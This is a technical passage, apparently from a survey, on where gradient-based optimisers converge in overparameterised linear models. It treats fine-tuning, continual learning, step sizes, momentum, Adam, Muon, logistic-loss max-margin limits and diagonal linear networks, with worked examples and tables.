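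With Gaussian inputs of identity covariance, training p weights on n examples from a fixed start w₀ gives an expected error of (1 − n/p)‖w₀ − θ‖², where θ is the true weight vector, plus a noise term that does not depend on w₀. Starting from pretrained weights is therefore better than starting from zero when the pretrained weights are closer to θ than zero is. For example, with 1,000 weights, 100 noiseless examples and a θ of length 1, the expected error is 0.9 from zero and 0.225 from a start at distance 0.5 from θ. From a start at distance 1.5 it is about 2.03, so starting from zero is better.

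*Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) lists two related approaches. One penalises distance from the pretrained weights. The other holds some weights at their pretrained values and takes the minimum-norm fit for the rest. *Generalization error of min-norm interpolators in transfer learning* (2024) analyses a third, which takes the minimum-norm solution of the old and new data together. Unlike fine-tuning, which needs only the old weights, this approach needs the old data.

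The distance is Euclidean only because the model is linear in its weights. In diagonal linear networks, where each coefficient of a linear model is built from several trainable weights, *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) finds a different measure of distance from the starting point. In a limiting case, a coefficient that was nonzero after pretraining can change without adding to the distance, as long as it keeps its sign.

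### Training on one task after another

Fine-tuning can undo some of what the model learned before, and repeating it on a sequence of tasks makes the losses easy to follow. Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, offer the example of a pedestrian detector for cars that engineers train in one country, then ship to another and train there. For a linear model trained to convergence on each task, the nearest-solution result gives the update

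w_new = w_old + X⁺(y − Xw_old),

where X and y belong to the current task alone. Geometrically, each round projects the weights onto the flat set of solutions for the current task.

Suppose the learner alternates between task A, an example with input (1, 1) and label 2, and task B, an example with input (1, 0) and label 0. Only the weights (0, 2) fit both.

| After training on | Weights | Absolute error on A | Absolute error on B | Distance from (0, 2) |
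|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 0) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A | (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 1.41 |
| B | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | (0.5, 1.5) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.71 |
| B | (0, 1.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Training on B worsens the fit to A, which is called catastrophic forgetting when it is severe. But each projection brings the weights closer to the joint solution, or at least no farther from it, as Evron and colleagues prove assuming that some weights fit all the tasks exactly. They define forgetting as the average squared loss on the tasks seen so far.

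With M tasks in a repeating cycle and suitably scaled data, forgetting after T rounds is at most M² times the smaller of 1/√T and p/T. If the tasks come in random order, expected forgetting is at most p/T, regardless of the number of tasks. These bounds hold even when the weights approach the joint solution arbitrarily slowly, because predictions can be nearly right while the weights are far from that solution. No such bound holds for an endless stream of new tasks, where forgetting can be as bad as possible.

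For two tasks seen once each, forgetting is worst when their inputs point in moderately different directions. If each task has a single input in the plane, the error on the first task is proportional to sin φ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the inputs. This error is zero for parallel and perpendicular inputs and largest at 45 degrees, the angle used in the table.

*Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting for Random Orthogonal Transformation Tasks* (2022) studies a linear model trained on one task from zero weights, then on a second task from the resulting weights. With enough weights, the final model has low test error on both tasks. This is probably because small sets of random inputs are nearly perpendicular to each other in a space of many dimensions, so training on the second task barely changes the fit to the first.

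Later work removed the dependence on p from the random-order bound. In *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2025), Attia, Schliserman and colleagues treated each projection as one step of stochastic gradient descent on a modified loss and obtained a bound of order 1/√T. The best known lower bound was 1/T. *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (2026) has since given a rate matching that order.

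### Sequential tasks in deep networks

*Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Schliserman, Buzaglo and colleagues, 2026) extends the projection result to networks whose output is multiplied by a fixed power of c when all the weights are multiplied by c, such as ReLU networks without bias terms. At each task, the learner minimises the training loss plus λ times the squared distance from the previous weights.

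For regression, the theorem assumes that the network can fit each task exactly. As λ falls to zero with the number of rounds fixed, the solutions approach projections of the previous weights onto the set of weights that fit the current task. For classification with the logistic loss, the weights grow without bound, so the theorem describes only their direction. Both theorems are about exact minimisers of the penalised loss. They don't establish whether gradient descent finds these minimisers.

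In a deep network the sets of solutions are curved, so a point can have several nearest solutions and repeated projection can fail. The paper proves this with a four-weight model, (u₁² − v₁²)x₁ + (u₂² − v₂²)x₂. The two tasks have inputs close to (1/9, 1) and (1/9, −1), and both labels are 1. Fitting both tasks requires a u₁ of at least 2. But the second input coordinate is about nine times as large as the first in magnitude, so if the weights start at zero, projecting onto either task's solutions changes only u₂ and v₂, and u₁ and v₁ stay at zero.

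After every round, the squared error on one of the two tasks is at least 3, even though some weights fit both. A plain linear model would slowly solve the same two tasks, closing about 2.4% of the remaining distance each round. Schliserman and colleagues show that the failure doesn't depend on a finely tuned dataset or the order of the tasks, and that it can also arise from random starts.

The positive local result is that the expected distance to the joint solutions shrinks geometrically if the network is smooth, the labels are nonzero and training starts close enough to a joint solution. Large pretrained models that already have a small loss on the new tasks may meet these conditions, though the theorem gives no way to check this. The guaranteed rate also tends to be slower for deeper networks.

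### How far to train on each task

Projection fits every label exactly, so when labels are noisy, training to convergence carries the latest task's noise into the weights. In *Optimal Explicit and Implicit Regularization Strengths in High-Dimensional Continual Linear Regression*, Karpel and Soudry (2026) calculate the best regularization strength. They compare an explicit penalty (λ/2)‖w − w_old‖² with the implicit regularization from taking only N gradient steps of size ε per task.

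Their analysis assumes independent input entries with variance v, fresh data for each task, and n and p growing at a fixed ratio α = n/p. The true weights can vary from task to task, as independent draws around a common mean. For a large number of tasks T, the best fixed step size is then approximately

ε = (ln T + ln Γ) / (2NvT),

where Γ is a constant that grows with the distance from the start to the mean true weights and shrinks with the noise. The test error matches that of the best explicit penalty up to a correction of order 1/T. An earlier paper by Karpel and colleagues had found that the best penalty grows almost in proportion to T when weights outnumber examples.

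The formula balances two errors. When every task has the same true weights, the influence of the starting weights decays roughly as exp(−2NvεT), while label noise leaves an error proportional to Nε. Larger steps reduce the first error faster but increase the second. If v = 1 and Γ = 10, training on each task should close about 3.5% of the gap to the true weights when T = 100, and about 0.5% when T = 1,000. With half as many examples as weights, training to convergence would close half the gap on average on each task. Training to convergence is the best choice only when the labels are noiseless and all tasks share the same true weights.

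The researchers tested the ln T/T scaling on MNIST, with digits 0–4 as one class and 5–9 as the other and noise added to the labels. The scaling held for a linear model and for a ReLU network with 200 hidden units, even though image pixels violate the independence assumption.

The two strengths are not always enough, and this rule does not always describe them well. If the true weights differ from the starting weights in only a few coordinates, a penalty with a separate strength for each coordinate can do better by an arbitrarily large factor. When the true weights oscillated from task to task instead of scattering around a mean, the best step size in the simulations stayed finite as the number of tasks grew.

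## Checking the step size and the optimiser

Training from zero still fails to reach the minimum-norm solution if the steps are too large to converge or the optimiser moves the weights out of the row space. One training example with input (2, 1) and label 5 can show both problems. The model fits it exactly when 2w₁ + w₂ = 5. The only positive eigenvalue of XᵀX/n is 5, and the minimum-norm solution is (2, 1), with squared norm 5.

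### How large the steps can be

Since each step multiplies the gap to the minimum-norm solution by 1 − εsᵢ along the eigenvector vᵢ, the gap shrinks in every direction only if this factor lies strictly between −1 and 1 for every positive eigenvalue. The largest eigenvalue therefore sets the limit:

ε < 2/sₘₐₓ.

In the example the limit is 0.4. Training from zero goes as follows on either side of it:

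| Step size | Factor on the gap | Weights after 1, 2 and 3 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | (1, 0.5), (1.5, 0.75), (1.75, 0.875) |
| 0.2 | 0 | (2, 1) from the first step on |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | (3, 1.5), (1.5, 0.75), (2.25, 1.125) |
| 0.4 | −1 | (4, 2), (0, 0), (4, 2) |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | (5, 2.5), (−2.5, −1.25), (8.75, 4.375) |

At a step size of 0.4, the weights alternate between two points forever and the loss stays at 12.5. At 0.5, the prediction error grows from 5 to about 288 in ten steps.

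Even when the weights diverge, they stay on the line through the origin and (2, 1), so a few oversized steps don't change the final solution if the later steps are small enough. For example, one step of size 1 sends the weights to (10, 5), and steps of size 0.1 then bring them to (2, 1).

With several eigenvalues, the largest limits the step size and the smallest positive one determines how long training takes. If the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.002, the step size must stay below 1, and reducing the error in the slow direction by 99% takes about 2,300 steps even at the best constant step size. Divergence is easy to notice, but a run that has stalled in a slow direction can easily look finished because that direction contributes little to the loss.

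The step-size limit, 2/sₘₐₓ, can be computed from the n × n matrix XXᵀ/n, which has the same positive eigenvalues as the p × p matrix XᵀX/n. Since sₘₐₓ never exceeds the average squared length of the training inputs, gradient descent converges with any positive step below 2 divided by that average.

### Mini-batches and noise

Stochastic gradient descent from zero also stays in the row space, because a step computed from a mini-batch, a small random subset of the examples, is still a sum of training inputs weighted by errors. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) state in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that the same is true of any method that starts in the row space and builds each new weight vector only from linear combinations of gradients, stochastic gradients and earlier weights. If such a method converges to a least-squares solution, that solution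 is X⁺y.

The condition for convergence is stricter for mini-batch descent than for full-batch descent, because each batch has its own largest eigenvalue. With two examples whose inputs are (2, 0) and (0, 2), both eigenvalues of XᵀX/n are 2, so full-batch descent converges for any step size below 1. A batch of one example has a largest eigenvalue of 4, which lowers the limit to 0.5. At ε = 0.75, each full-batch step halves the size of both errors, while a single-example step doubles the error on the example it uses.

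If some weights fit every label, the errors shrink to zero as training approaches them, so the steps shrink too and a constant step size works. If labels conflict, steps on single examples don't shrink to zero. Suppose the input (2, 1) appears twice, with labels 4 and 6. The minimum-norm solution is still (2, 1), which predicts 5. With ε = 0.1, a step on one randomly drawn example moves the prediction halfway to that example's label, so the prediction never settles. In the long run it is spread evenly between 4 and 6, with a standard deviation of about 0.58. At ε = 0.01 the standard deviation is still about 0.16.

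The weights fluctuate only within the row space, so either shrinking the step size towards zero or averaging the weights over many steps leads to (2, 1). The step size must shrink slowly enough that the sum of the step sizes is infinite, for instance in proportion to 1/k. Mini-batches also affect test error before convergence.

Noise added directly to the weights is more harmful, because no later gradient step corrects its null-space part. In *Theory of Deep Learning III*, Poggio, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2018) predicted that this part would grow like a random walk, in proportion to √m after m perturbations. They also took a five-layer convolutional network that had reached zero training error on CIFAR-10 images and added Gaussian noise to every layer every 100 passes through the data. Training brought the training loss back to its old level each time, but the weight norm and the test loss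 kept rising.

In the linear model with 1,000 weights and 100 examples, one round of noise with standard deviation 0.01 adds 0.09 to the expected squared norm of the null-space part. A hundred rounds add 9, as much as the random start with standard deviation 0.1. Training methods that add noise to gradients to protect privacy also increase this expected squared norm in a linear model.

### Momentum and conjugate gradients

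Momentum adds to each step a fraction β of the previous one:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (ε/n) Xᵀ(y − Xwₖ) + β(wₖ − wₖ₋₁).

With momentum, each update adds the current weights, a gradient step and β times the previous step. If training starts at zero, all three terms lie in the row space of X, so training again ends at X⁺y. The argument fails if the momentum term carries over from training on other data, because the old steps need not lie in the new row space. For β between 0 and 1, the step size limit rises to 2(1 + β)/sₘₐₓ, which is 0.76 in the example when β = 0.9.

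The path is different. Nesterov's accelerated method, a refinement of momentum, computes the gradient at a point slightly ahead of the current weights. Sheng and Ali (2022), in *Accelerated Gradient Flow*, derive its spectral filter in the limit of small steps:

1 − 2J₁(t√s)/(t√s).

Here J₁ is a Bessel function, which oscillates with slowly decreasing amplitude, and k steps of size ε correspond to a time of about t = k√ε. Coordinates with s = 0 do not move. For positive s, the filter first reaches 1 at t√s ≈ 3.83, overshoots to about 1.13, and then oscillates as it converges to 1. In the example, the weights reach about (2.26, 1.13) at t = 2.3, whereas gradient flow never passes (2, 1).

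Nesterov's method is faster in directions where gradient descent is slow. For s = 0.002 and a step size of 0.5, gradient descent needs about 4,600 steps to close 99% of the gap, while Nesterov's method first closes it completely after about 120 steps and then overshoots. Sheng and Ali show that the test error can also oscillate along the path, and that accelerated methods can quickly amplify label noise, so stopping them early needs more care.

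Enough friction removes the overshoot. In *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent in Overparametrized Models*, Wang, Fu and colleagues solve the continuous-time equation for ordinary momentum with friction of at least 2√s. At exactly 2√s the filter is 1 − (1 + t√s)exp(−t√s), which rises steadily to 1. Despite the title, their regression analysis assumes that X has no null space. The filter still applies when X has one, because momentum that starts at rest never moves a null-space coordinate.

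Conjugate gradients, a method for solving linear systems, also needs only products with X and Xᵀ. Python's scikit-learn library uses it by default for ridge regression with sparse inputs. After k steps from zero, its weights have the lowest training loss among all linear combinations of the k vectors Xᵀy, (XᵀX)Xᵀy, …, (XᵀX)ᵏ⁻¹Xᵀy. These vectors all lie in the row space of X, so the method also ends at X⁺y.

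In exact arithmetic, it needs at most one step for each distinct positive eigenvalue, which means one step in the example and two when the eigenvalues are 2 and 0.002.

The spectral filter for conjugate gradients at each step depends on the labels as well as the eigenvalues. Even so, *Comparing regularisation paths of (conjugate) gradient estimators in ridge regression* bounds the method's prediction error on the training inputs at each step by a constant times the error of gradient flow at a matching, data-dependent time. In the paper's simulations and real-data example, the paths of conjugate gradients, gradient descent and ridge regression were very similar.

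### Rescaling the gradient by a fixed matrix

A preconditioner is a matrix P that multiplies the gradient before each step. Let P be symmetric with positive eigenvalues, and keep it fixed during training:

wₖ₊₁ = wₖ + (ε/n) P Xᵀ(y − Xwₖ).

The steps now lie in P times the row space, which is usually a different subspace. To find the endpoint, write w = P^(1/2)v. The update for v is plain gradient descent on the inputs P^(1/2)xⱼ, so v converges to the shortest solution of that problem. Since ‖v‖² = wᵀP⁻¹w, training from zero ends at the least-squares solution that minimises

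wᵀP⁻¹w.

With a fixed positive definite preconditioner P, gradient descent from zero on the loss ‖Xw − y‖²/(2n) converges to PXᵀ(XPXᵀ)⁻¹y if no training input is a linear combination of the others. The step size must be less than 2 divided by the largest eigenvalue of P^(1/2)XᵀXP^(1/2)/n.

With P = diag(1, 4), the second weight's step size is four times the first's. Then PXᵀ is (2, 4), XPXᵀ is 8, and the endpoint is (2, 4) · 5/8 = (1.25, 2.5). It fits the label, but its squared norm is about 7.81, against 5 for the minimum-norm solution (2, 1). Among weights that fit the label, the endpoint minimises w₁² + w₂²/4, which equals 3.125 there and 4.25 at (2, 1).

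As λ falls to zero, the solution of ridge regression with the penalty (λ/2)wᵀP⁻¹w tends to the endpoint of gradient descent from zero with the fixed preconditioner P. The equivalence therefore still holds, but both methods now minimise the norm √(wᵀP⁻¹w) instead of the Euclidean norm.

It is easy to introduce a fixed preconditioner by accident, either by setting a separate learning rate for each group of weights or by rescaling the inputs. For example, doubling the second feature turns the input into (2, 2), whose minimum-norm solution is (1.25, 1.25). In the original units those weights are (1.25, 2.5), which is the endpoint for P = diag(1, 4). Standardising each feature before training changes the selected solution in the same way.

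Some preconditioners, for example the damped Newton choice P = (XᵀX/n + δI)⁻¹ with δ > 0, speed up the slow directions without changing the solution. This P maps the row space to itself, so gradient descent from zero still ends at X⁺y.

Steepest descent moves in the direction that lowers the loss fastest for a given length, with length measured in some chosen norm. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, from zero, it reaches the exact fit with the smallest such norm when the norm has the form √(wᵀP⁻¹w), but not for norms in general. The paper's counterexample uses the inputs (1, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 0) with labels 1 and 10, and measures length by (Σ|vᵢ|^(4/3))^(3/4). From zero, steepest descent in this norm reached different exact fits for different step sizes. Even in the limit of infinitely small steps, it did not reach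 the fit with the smallest such norm.

### Adaptive methods

AdaGrad, RMSProp and Adam divide each coordinate of the gradient by a running measure of its past size, and Adam adds momentum. This scaling is a preconditioner that changes during training, so no single matrix P describes the endpoint.

In the example with input (2, 1), every gradient is a multiple of (2, 1), so the first coordinate's gradient is always twice the second's, and so is its measured size. Dividing each gradient by its measured size cancels the factor of two, so both weights move by equal amounts and end where 3w₁ = 5, at (5/3, 5/3), with squared norm about 5.56. Wilson and colleagues prove a general lemma: if some exact fit is proportional to the signs of Xᵀy, all three methods converge to it from zero. The lemma leaves out the small constant that implementations add to the denominator, and this constant shifts the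 endpoint slightly.

Sign descent moves every weight by the same amount ε against the sign of its gradient. With ε = 0.01, each step changes the prediction by 0.03, so after 166 steps the weights alternate between (1.66, 1.66) and (1.67, 1.67). With steps that shrink to zero but have an infinite sum, they converge to (5/3, 5/3). Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove this convergence for any single input and show that the endpoint minimises the largest absolute weight among exact solutions. When training starts from pretrained weights, the same holds for the change in the weights. They use sign descent as a stand-in for Adam, which they call challenging to analyse directly, but their small regression run with Adam reached the same kind of solution.

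With more examples, often no exact fit is proportional to the signs, and the endpoint can depend on the step size. Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2026) prove such a dependence in *Dual Space Preconditioning for Gradient Descent in the Overparameterized Regime*, using a single example and an update that transforms each coordinate separately. They also observe it numerically for a simplified version of Adam.

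With gradient clipping, which caps large gradients, the step size can affect where the weights end up. If each coordinate of the gradient is capped at 1, both coordinates hit the cap early in training, and the weights move along (1, 1). Near the end neither does, and the weights move along (2, 1). The endpoint depends on how far the weights move in each phase, which depends on the step size. It is (1.7, 1.6) for steps of 0.3 and about (1.72, 1.57) for very small steps.

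Clipping the length of the whole gradient is safer, because it only shortens the step. Ghane and colleagues prove that, for any batch size, methods of this kind converge to the same solution as gradient descent if the labels can be fitted and the steps are small enough.

| Method, starting at zero | Endpoint | Squared norm | Prediction for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, momentum, conjugate gradients | (2, 1) | 5 | 2 |
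| Fixed scaling diag(1, 4) | (1.25, 2.5) | 7.81 | 1.25 |
| Clipping each coordinate at 1, very small steps | (1.72, 1.57) | 5.40 | 1.72 |
| Sign descent with shrinking steps | (5/3, 5/3) | 5.56 | 1.67 |

Projecting the final weights onto the row space repairs the solution from an Adam run. Adding an explicit ridge penalty to the loss also works, because the loss then has only one minimiser, which any convergent optimiser will reach. Switching to plain gradient descent at the end of the run does not help, because all the endpoints in the table already have zero gradient, and gradient steps cannot change the null-space part of the weights.

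### Whether a different endpoint is worse

Wilson and colleagues built a case in which adaptive methods reach a much worse solution than the minimum-norm one. Each example has a label of 1 or −1. The first feature equals the label, the next two always equal 1, and each remaining feature appears in only one example. If most training labels are positive, the adaptive methods give equal weight to the first three features. On a new example these contribute the label plus 2, which is always positive, so the model classifies every new example as positive. The minimum-norm solution makes no errors on new examples as long as the positive training examples number more than a third of the negative ones.

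The same paper reported that tuned stochastic gradient descent, with or without momentum, performed better than the adaptive methods on new data in four deep-learning tasks, even where the adaptive methods reached an equal or lower training loss. Preferring stochastic gradient descent has not held up as a general rule, since Qu and colleagues describe Adam as the dominant optimiser for large language models.

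Some later theoretical results also favour Adam. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) studies sparse regression, where only a few true weights are nonzero, using diagonal linear networks and noisy labels. Adam recovers the true weights from fewer examples than stochastic gradient descent does in this setting, though the advantage can reverse in other models. The minimum-norm solution is not always the best predictor either, and *Optimal Implicit Bias in Linear Regression* (2025) optimises the implicit bias for the data at hand.

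### Muon

Developers have used Muon, a recent optimiser for weight matrices, to train language models with up to a trillion parameters. Muon adds momentum to the gradient matrix, then replaces the result with an approximation to its polar factor. The polar factor has the same singular directions (the matrix's principal input and output directions) but gives them all equal strength.

For a linear model with several outputs, trained from zero to an exact fit, replacing the gradient with its polar factor changes the path but not the endpoint. Let W have one column of weights per output, so the predictions are XW, and let Y hold the labels. Each column of the gradient G = Xᵀ(XW − Y)/n lies in the row space of X. The polar factor is G(GᵀG)^(−1/2), with a pseudoinverse where needed. Multiplying G on the right only mixes its columns, so the weights stay in the row space and end at the minimum-norm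 solution X⁺Y. Ghane and colleagues call such preconditioners "span-preserving" and prove convergence for smooth ones.

The polar factor is not smooth at zero, and exact Muon needs shrinking steps to converge. Qu and colleagues prove that, with such steps and a single input x, Muon converges to yxᵀ/‖x‖², where y is the vector of labels and the rows of the weight matrix now correspond to outputs. They describe this as the exact fit with the smallest spectral norm (largest singular value). Plain gradient descent converges to the same matrix.

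In practice, Muon approximates the polar factor with a few rounds of a polynomial formula. *From Spectral to Frobenius* (2026) examines whether this approximation changes which solutions Muon tends towards in classification. In the linear regression model, the approximation cannot change the endpoint, because each round multiplies G on the right by a matrix.

Muon does change the endpoint when each input is a matrix. If the two weights of the running example are on the diagonal of a 2 × 2 matrix W, the prediction is 2W₁₁ + W₂₂ and the label is 5. The gradient is a multiple of diag(2, 1). Muon steps along the gradient's polar factor, which is the identity matrix or its negative, so it ends at diag(5/3, 5/3), while gradient descent ends at diag(2, 1).

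Beneventano, Abdelmoneum and Poggio (2026) argue in *The Spectral Dynamics and Noise Geometry of Muon* that Muon favours such equal singular values in regression more broadly. The paper is almost entirely AI-written, and its authors invite scrutiny. Their experiments with matrix inputs fit the calculation above. Their theory, however, concerns the model XW = Y and relies on leftover momentum to keep moving the weights among exact fits. In that model the momentum and its polar factor lie in the row space of X, so they have no component along the directions that preserve the fit. The proposed flattening of the singular values therefore cannot act on weights that started at zero.

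Most other theory attributes Muon's advantage mainly to faster or more balanced learning, according to the review in *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (Braun, Hashimoto and Imaizumi, 2026). For example, in a study of two-layer linear regression, Muon-like updates learn the components of the solution at more even rates than gradient descent does. These explanations leave open whether the final solution itself can predict better or worse. The paper examines that question in a classification model with some wrong labels. Late in training, idealised Muon generally predicts better than gradient descent when the noise features that let the model memorise individual examples share a direction, and it can predict worse when they are spread over many directions.

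## Checking the loss and how the weights enter the model

The proofs so far used squared error and predictions of the form xᵀw. Classifiers usually train on a different loss, and neural networks multiply weights together to compute a prediction. A version of the equivalence still holds when the loss changes, but it can fail when the weights enter the model differently, even if the model can make exactly the same predictions as before.

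### Logistic loss has no finite minimiser

In a two-class problem each label is 1 or −1, and a linear model predicts the sign of xᵀw. The logistic loss is

L(w) = (1/n) Σⱼ log(1 + exp(−yⱼxⱼᵀw)).

The score yⱼxⱼᵀw is positive when the model classifies example j correctly. The data are linearly separable if some w gives every training example a positive score. When there are more weights than examples and no input is a linear combination of the others, such a w always exists, because the weights can match any labels exactly.

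Doubling a w that separates the classes doubles every score and lowers the loss. The loss approaches zero but never reaches it, so no w minimizes it. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent with a small constant step drives the loss to zero and the length of w to infinity from any starting point. The direction w/‖w‖ can still converge, and the predicted class depends only on this direction.

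The limit is the direction of the maximum-margin separator, the hyperplane that separates the classes and lies as far as possible from the nearest example. As a formula, it is

ŵ = the shortest w with yⱼxⱼᵀw ≥ 1 for every j.

This is again a minimum-norm problem, with inequalities where least squares had equalities.

The argument is easiest with the exponential loss exp(−yⱼxⱼᵀw), which the logistic loss closely resembles when the score is large. Each gradient step is a sum of the vectors yⱼxⱼ weighted by exp(−yⱼxⱼᵀw). As w grows along some direction, the examples with the smallest score, called support vectors, come to dominate this sum, because all the other weights are exponentially smaller. The direction of w therefore tends to a combination of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Rescaled so that the smallest score is 1, such a combination meets the optimality conditions of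 the maximum-margin problem, so it must be ŵ. This sketch takes for granted that a limiting direction exists. The full proof establishes it and gives

w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where t counts steps and the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the exceptional ones it grows no faster than log log t.

Squared error and logistic loss can give quite different classifiers. Take the inputs (1, 0) and (3, 1), both with label 1. Squared error gives the weights (1, −2), which give both examples a score of 1. With logistic loss, the weights converge in direction to (1, 0), with scores in the ratio 1 to 3. The results differ because squared error penalizes a score of 3 for exceeding the label, and logistic loss doesn't. If every example is a support vector, the difference vanishes and ŵ = X⁺y.

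### A start that fades slowly

Gradient steps on the logistic loss, like those on squared error, never change the null-space part of the starting weights. But with the logistic loss the rest of w grows without limit, so the null-space part has less and less effect on the direction of w. The predicted class of an input orthogonal to every training input still depends on the null-space part, however long training runs.

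The starting point's relative influence on the weights shrinks slowly. Suppose the only example has input (2, 1) and label 1, and gradient flow starts at (−1, 2), which lies in the null space. The weights are then a(t)(2, 1) + (−1, 2), where a(t) grows roughly as (1/5) log(5t).

| Time t | Training loss | Angle between w(t) and (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 30° |
| 10⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 18° |
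| 10¹² | 2 × 10⁻¹³ | 10° |

In general the loss falls as 1/t, while the distance between the current direction and its limit falls only as 1/log t. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, with a fixed step size, losses with exponential tails have the best rate in a large family of losses. For the exponential loss, increasing the step size to compensate for the vanishing gradients improves the rate to log(t)/√t.

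Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 images without regularisation. Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.1 to 0.00003 and the norm of the last layer's weights doubled. The validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, yet the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. The linear theory predicts this pattern, because the loss on any validation example that ŵ misclassifies grows like log t even as the margin improves. Soudry and colleagues therefore advise using the validation error, not the validation loss, to decide when to stop training. In their experiments, momentum did not change the limiting direction, but Adam had not reached the maximum-margin direction after two million epochs.

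*On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) points out that the result helps explain why predictions on new data are good, because standard bounds on test error get tighter as the margin grows.

### The ridge path turns the same way

Adding (λ/2)‖w‖² to the logistic loss restores a unique finite minimiser w(λ). As λ falls to zero, w(λ) grows without bound, because the loss can approach zero only if the weights keep growing. Rosset, Zhu and Hastie prove in *Margin Maximizing Loss Functions* that the direction of w(λ) also tends to the maximum-margin separator.

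The proof compares two vectors of the same length R, so the penalty is equal for both. Let u be a unit vector whose smallest score is m, and let u′ be a unit vector with a larger smallest score m′. With exponential loss, the total loss over the n examples is at least exp(−Rm) for Ru and at most n·exp(−Rm′) for Ru′. Ru′ therefore has the lower loss once R(m′ − m) exceeds log n. With 1,000 examples and m′ − m = 0.1, this is guaranteed once R passes about 69. Since w(λ) becomes arbitrarily long, it cannot keep pointing along u or any direction close to u.

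The weights therefore grow without bound under both methods, but their direction converges to the same limit. If the classes overlap enough for the logistic loss to have a finite minimiser, the minimisers again form a flat set, and both methods converge to its shortest member. In either case, entering an intercept b as the weight on a constant input of 1 makes both methods minimise ‖w‖² + b², while the standard support vector machine leaves b² out.

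The comparison fails for losses that decay slowly. With a loss of 1/score, the better direction has a lower loss only by the constant factor m′/m at every length, and many other examples can outweigh one badly placed example. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, give an example with three clouds of points, where one distant cloud pulls the classifier away from the maximum-margin direction. Even there, training and ridge regression agree. Their theorem covers every convex loss that strictly decreases to zero, provided that no finite weights minimise the training loss and the steps are small. If either gradient descent or the regularised solution converges to a direction, the other converges to the same one.

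The proof uses a property of gradient descent that also appeared in the geometric proof for least squares: a small step never moves the weights away from a point with lower loss. Let w̄(B) be the lowest-loss weights of length at most B. Until the weights become longer than B, their loss is no lower than that of w̄(B), so gradient descent cannot move them away from it. If training headed in one direction and w̄(B) lay in another for arbitrarily large B, the weights would eventually have to move away from w̄(B), so the two directions must agree. This argument does not use the exponential tail of the loss, so the agreement between the two methods does not depend on it, although the maximum margin does. The theorem concerns only the limits, and early-stopped logistic regression need not match a ridge solution.

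The result of Rosset and colleagues also holds for other penalties, each with its own definition of margin. *Boosting as a Regularized Path to a Maximum Margin Classifier* (Rosset, Zhu and Hastie, 2004) shows that boosting approximately follows the path of solutions obtained by penalizing the sum of absolute values, Σ|wᵢ|. Changing how the weights enter the model is enough to make the same sum appear in regression.

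### Squaring the weights

The simplest kind of diagonal linear network has two trainable weights per coefficient:

wᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

The weights can still represent every w, so the set of possible predictions is unchanged. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, start all the uᵢ and vᵢ at the same value α > 0. The coefficients w then start at zero for every α, and a zero start would guarantee the minimum-norm solution in plain linear regression.

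Write h = Xᵀ(y − Xw)/n for the downhill direction in w. By the chain rule, gradient flow on u and v gives

duᵢ/dt = 2uᵢhᵢ and dvᵢ/dt = −2vᵢhᵢ.

With Hᵢ the integral of hᵢ over time, the solutions are uᵢ = α exp(2Hᵢ) and vᵢ = α exp(−2Hᵢ). Subtracting the squares gives wᵢ = 2α² sinh(4Hᵢ), or

arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²) = 4Hᵢ.

The vector H is a sum of training inputs weighted by accumulated errors, so it lies in the row space. In plain linear regression w itself lies there, whereas here a transformed version of w does.

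That is enough to identify the endpoint. Among exact fits, a vector w minimises a convex penalty Q precisely when the gradient of Q at w lies in the row space. So Q must be the function whose derivative in wᵢ is arcsinh(wᵢ/2α²). Integrating gives the penalty of Woodworth and colleagues:

Q(w) = α² Σᵢ q(wᵢ/α²), where q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

If training reaches an exact fit, it reaches the one with the smallest Q. When α is large, every wᵢ/α² is small and q(z) is close to z²/4, so Q is nearly proportional to the squared Euclidean norm. When α is tiny, q(z) behaves like |z| log|z|, and the logarithm is nearly the same for all coefficients that aren't negligible, so Q is nearly proportional to Σ|wᵢ|.

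The mechanism is visible in the speed of each coefficient. The product uᵢvᵢ stays at α² throughout, and so

dwᵢ/dt = 4√(wᵢ² + 4α⁴) · hᵢ.

With a large α the square root is almost constant, and this is ordinary gradient flow running faster. With a small α the speed is proportional to |wᵢ|, so a coefficient that becomes larger than the others early grows faster still and accounts for most of the fit.

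In the example with input (2, 1) and target 5, the weights that fit the target with the smallest Euclidean norm are (2, 1), and those with the smallest sum of absolute values are (2.5, 0).

| Starting value α | Endpoint |
|---|---|
| 10 | (2.00, 1.00) |
| 1 | (2.04, 0.92) |
| 0.1 | (2.42, 0.155) |
| 0.01 | (2.49, 0.016) |

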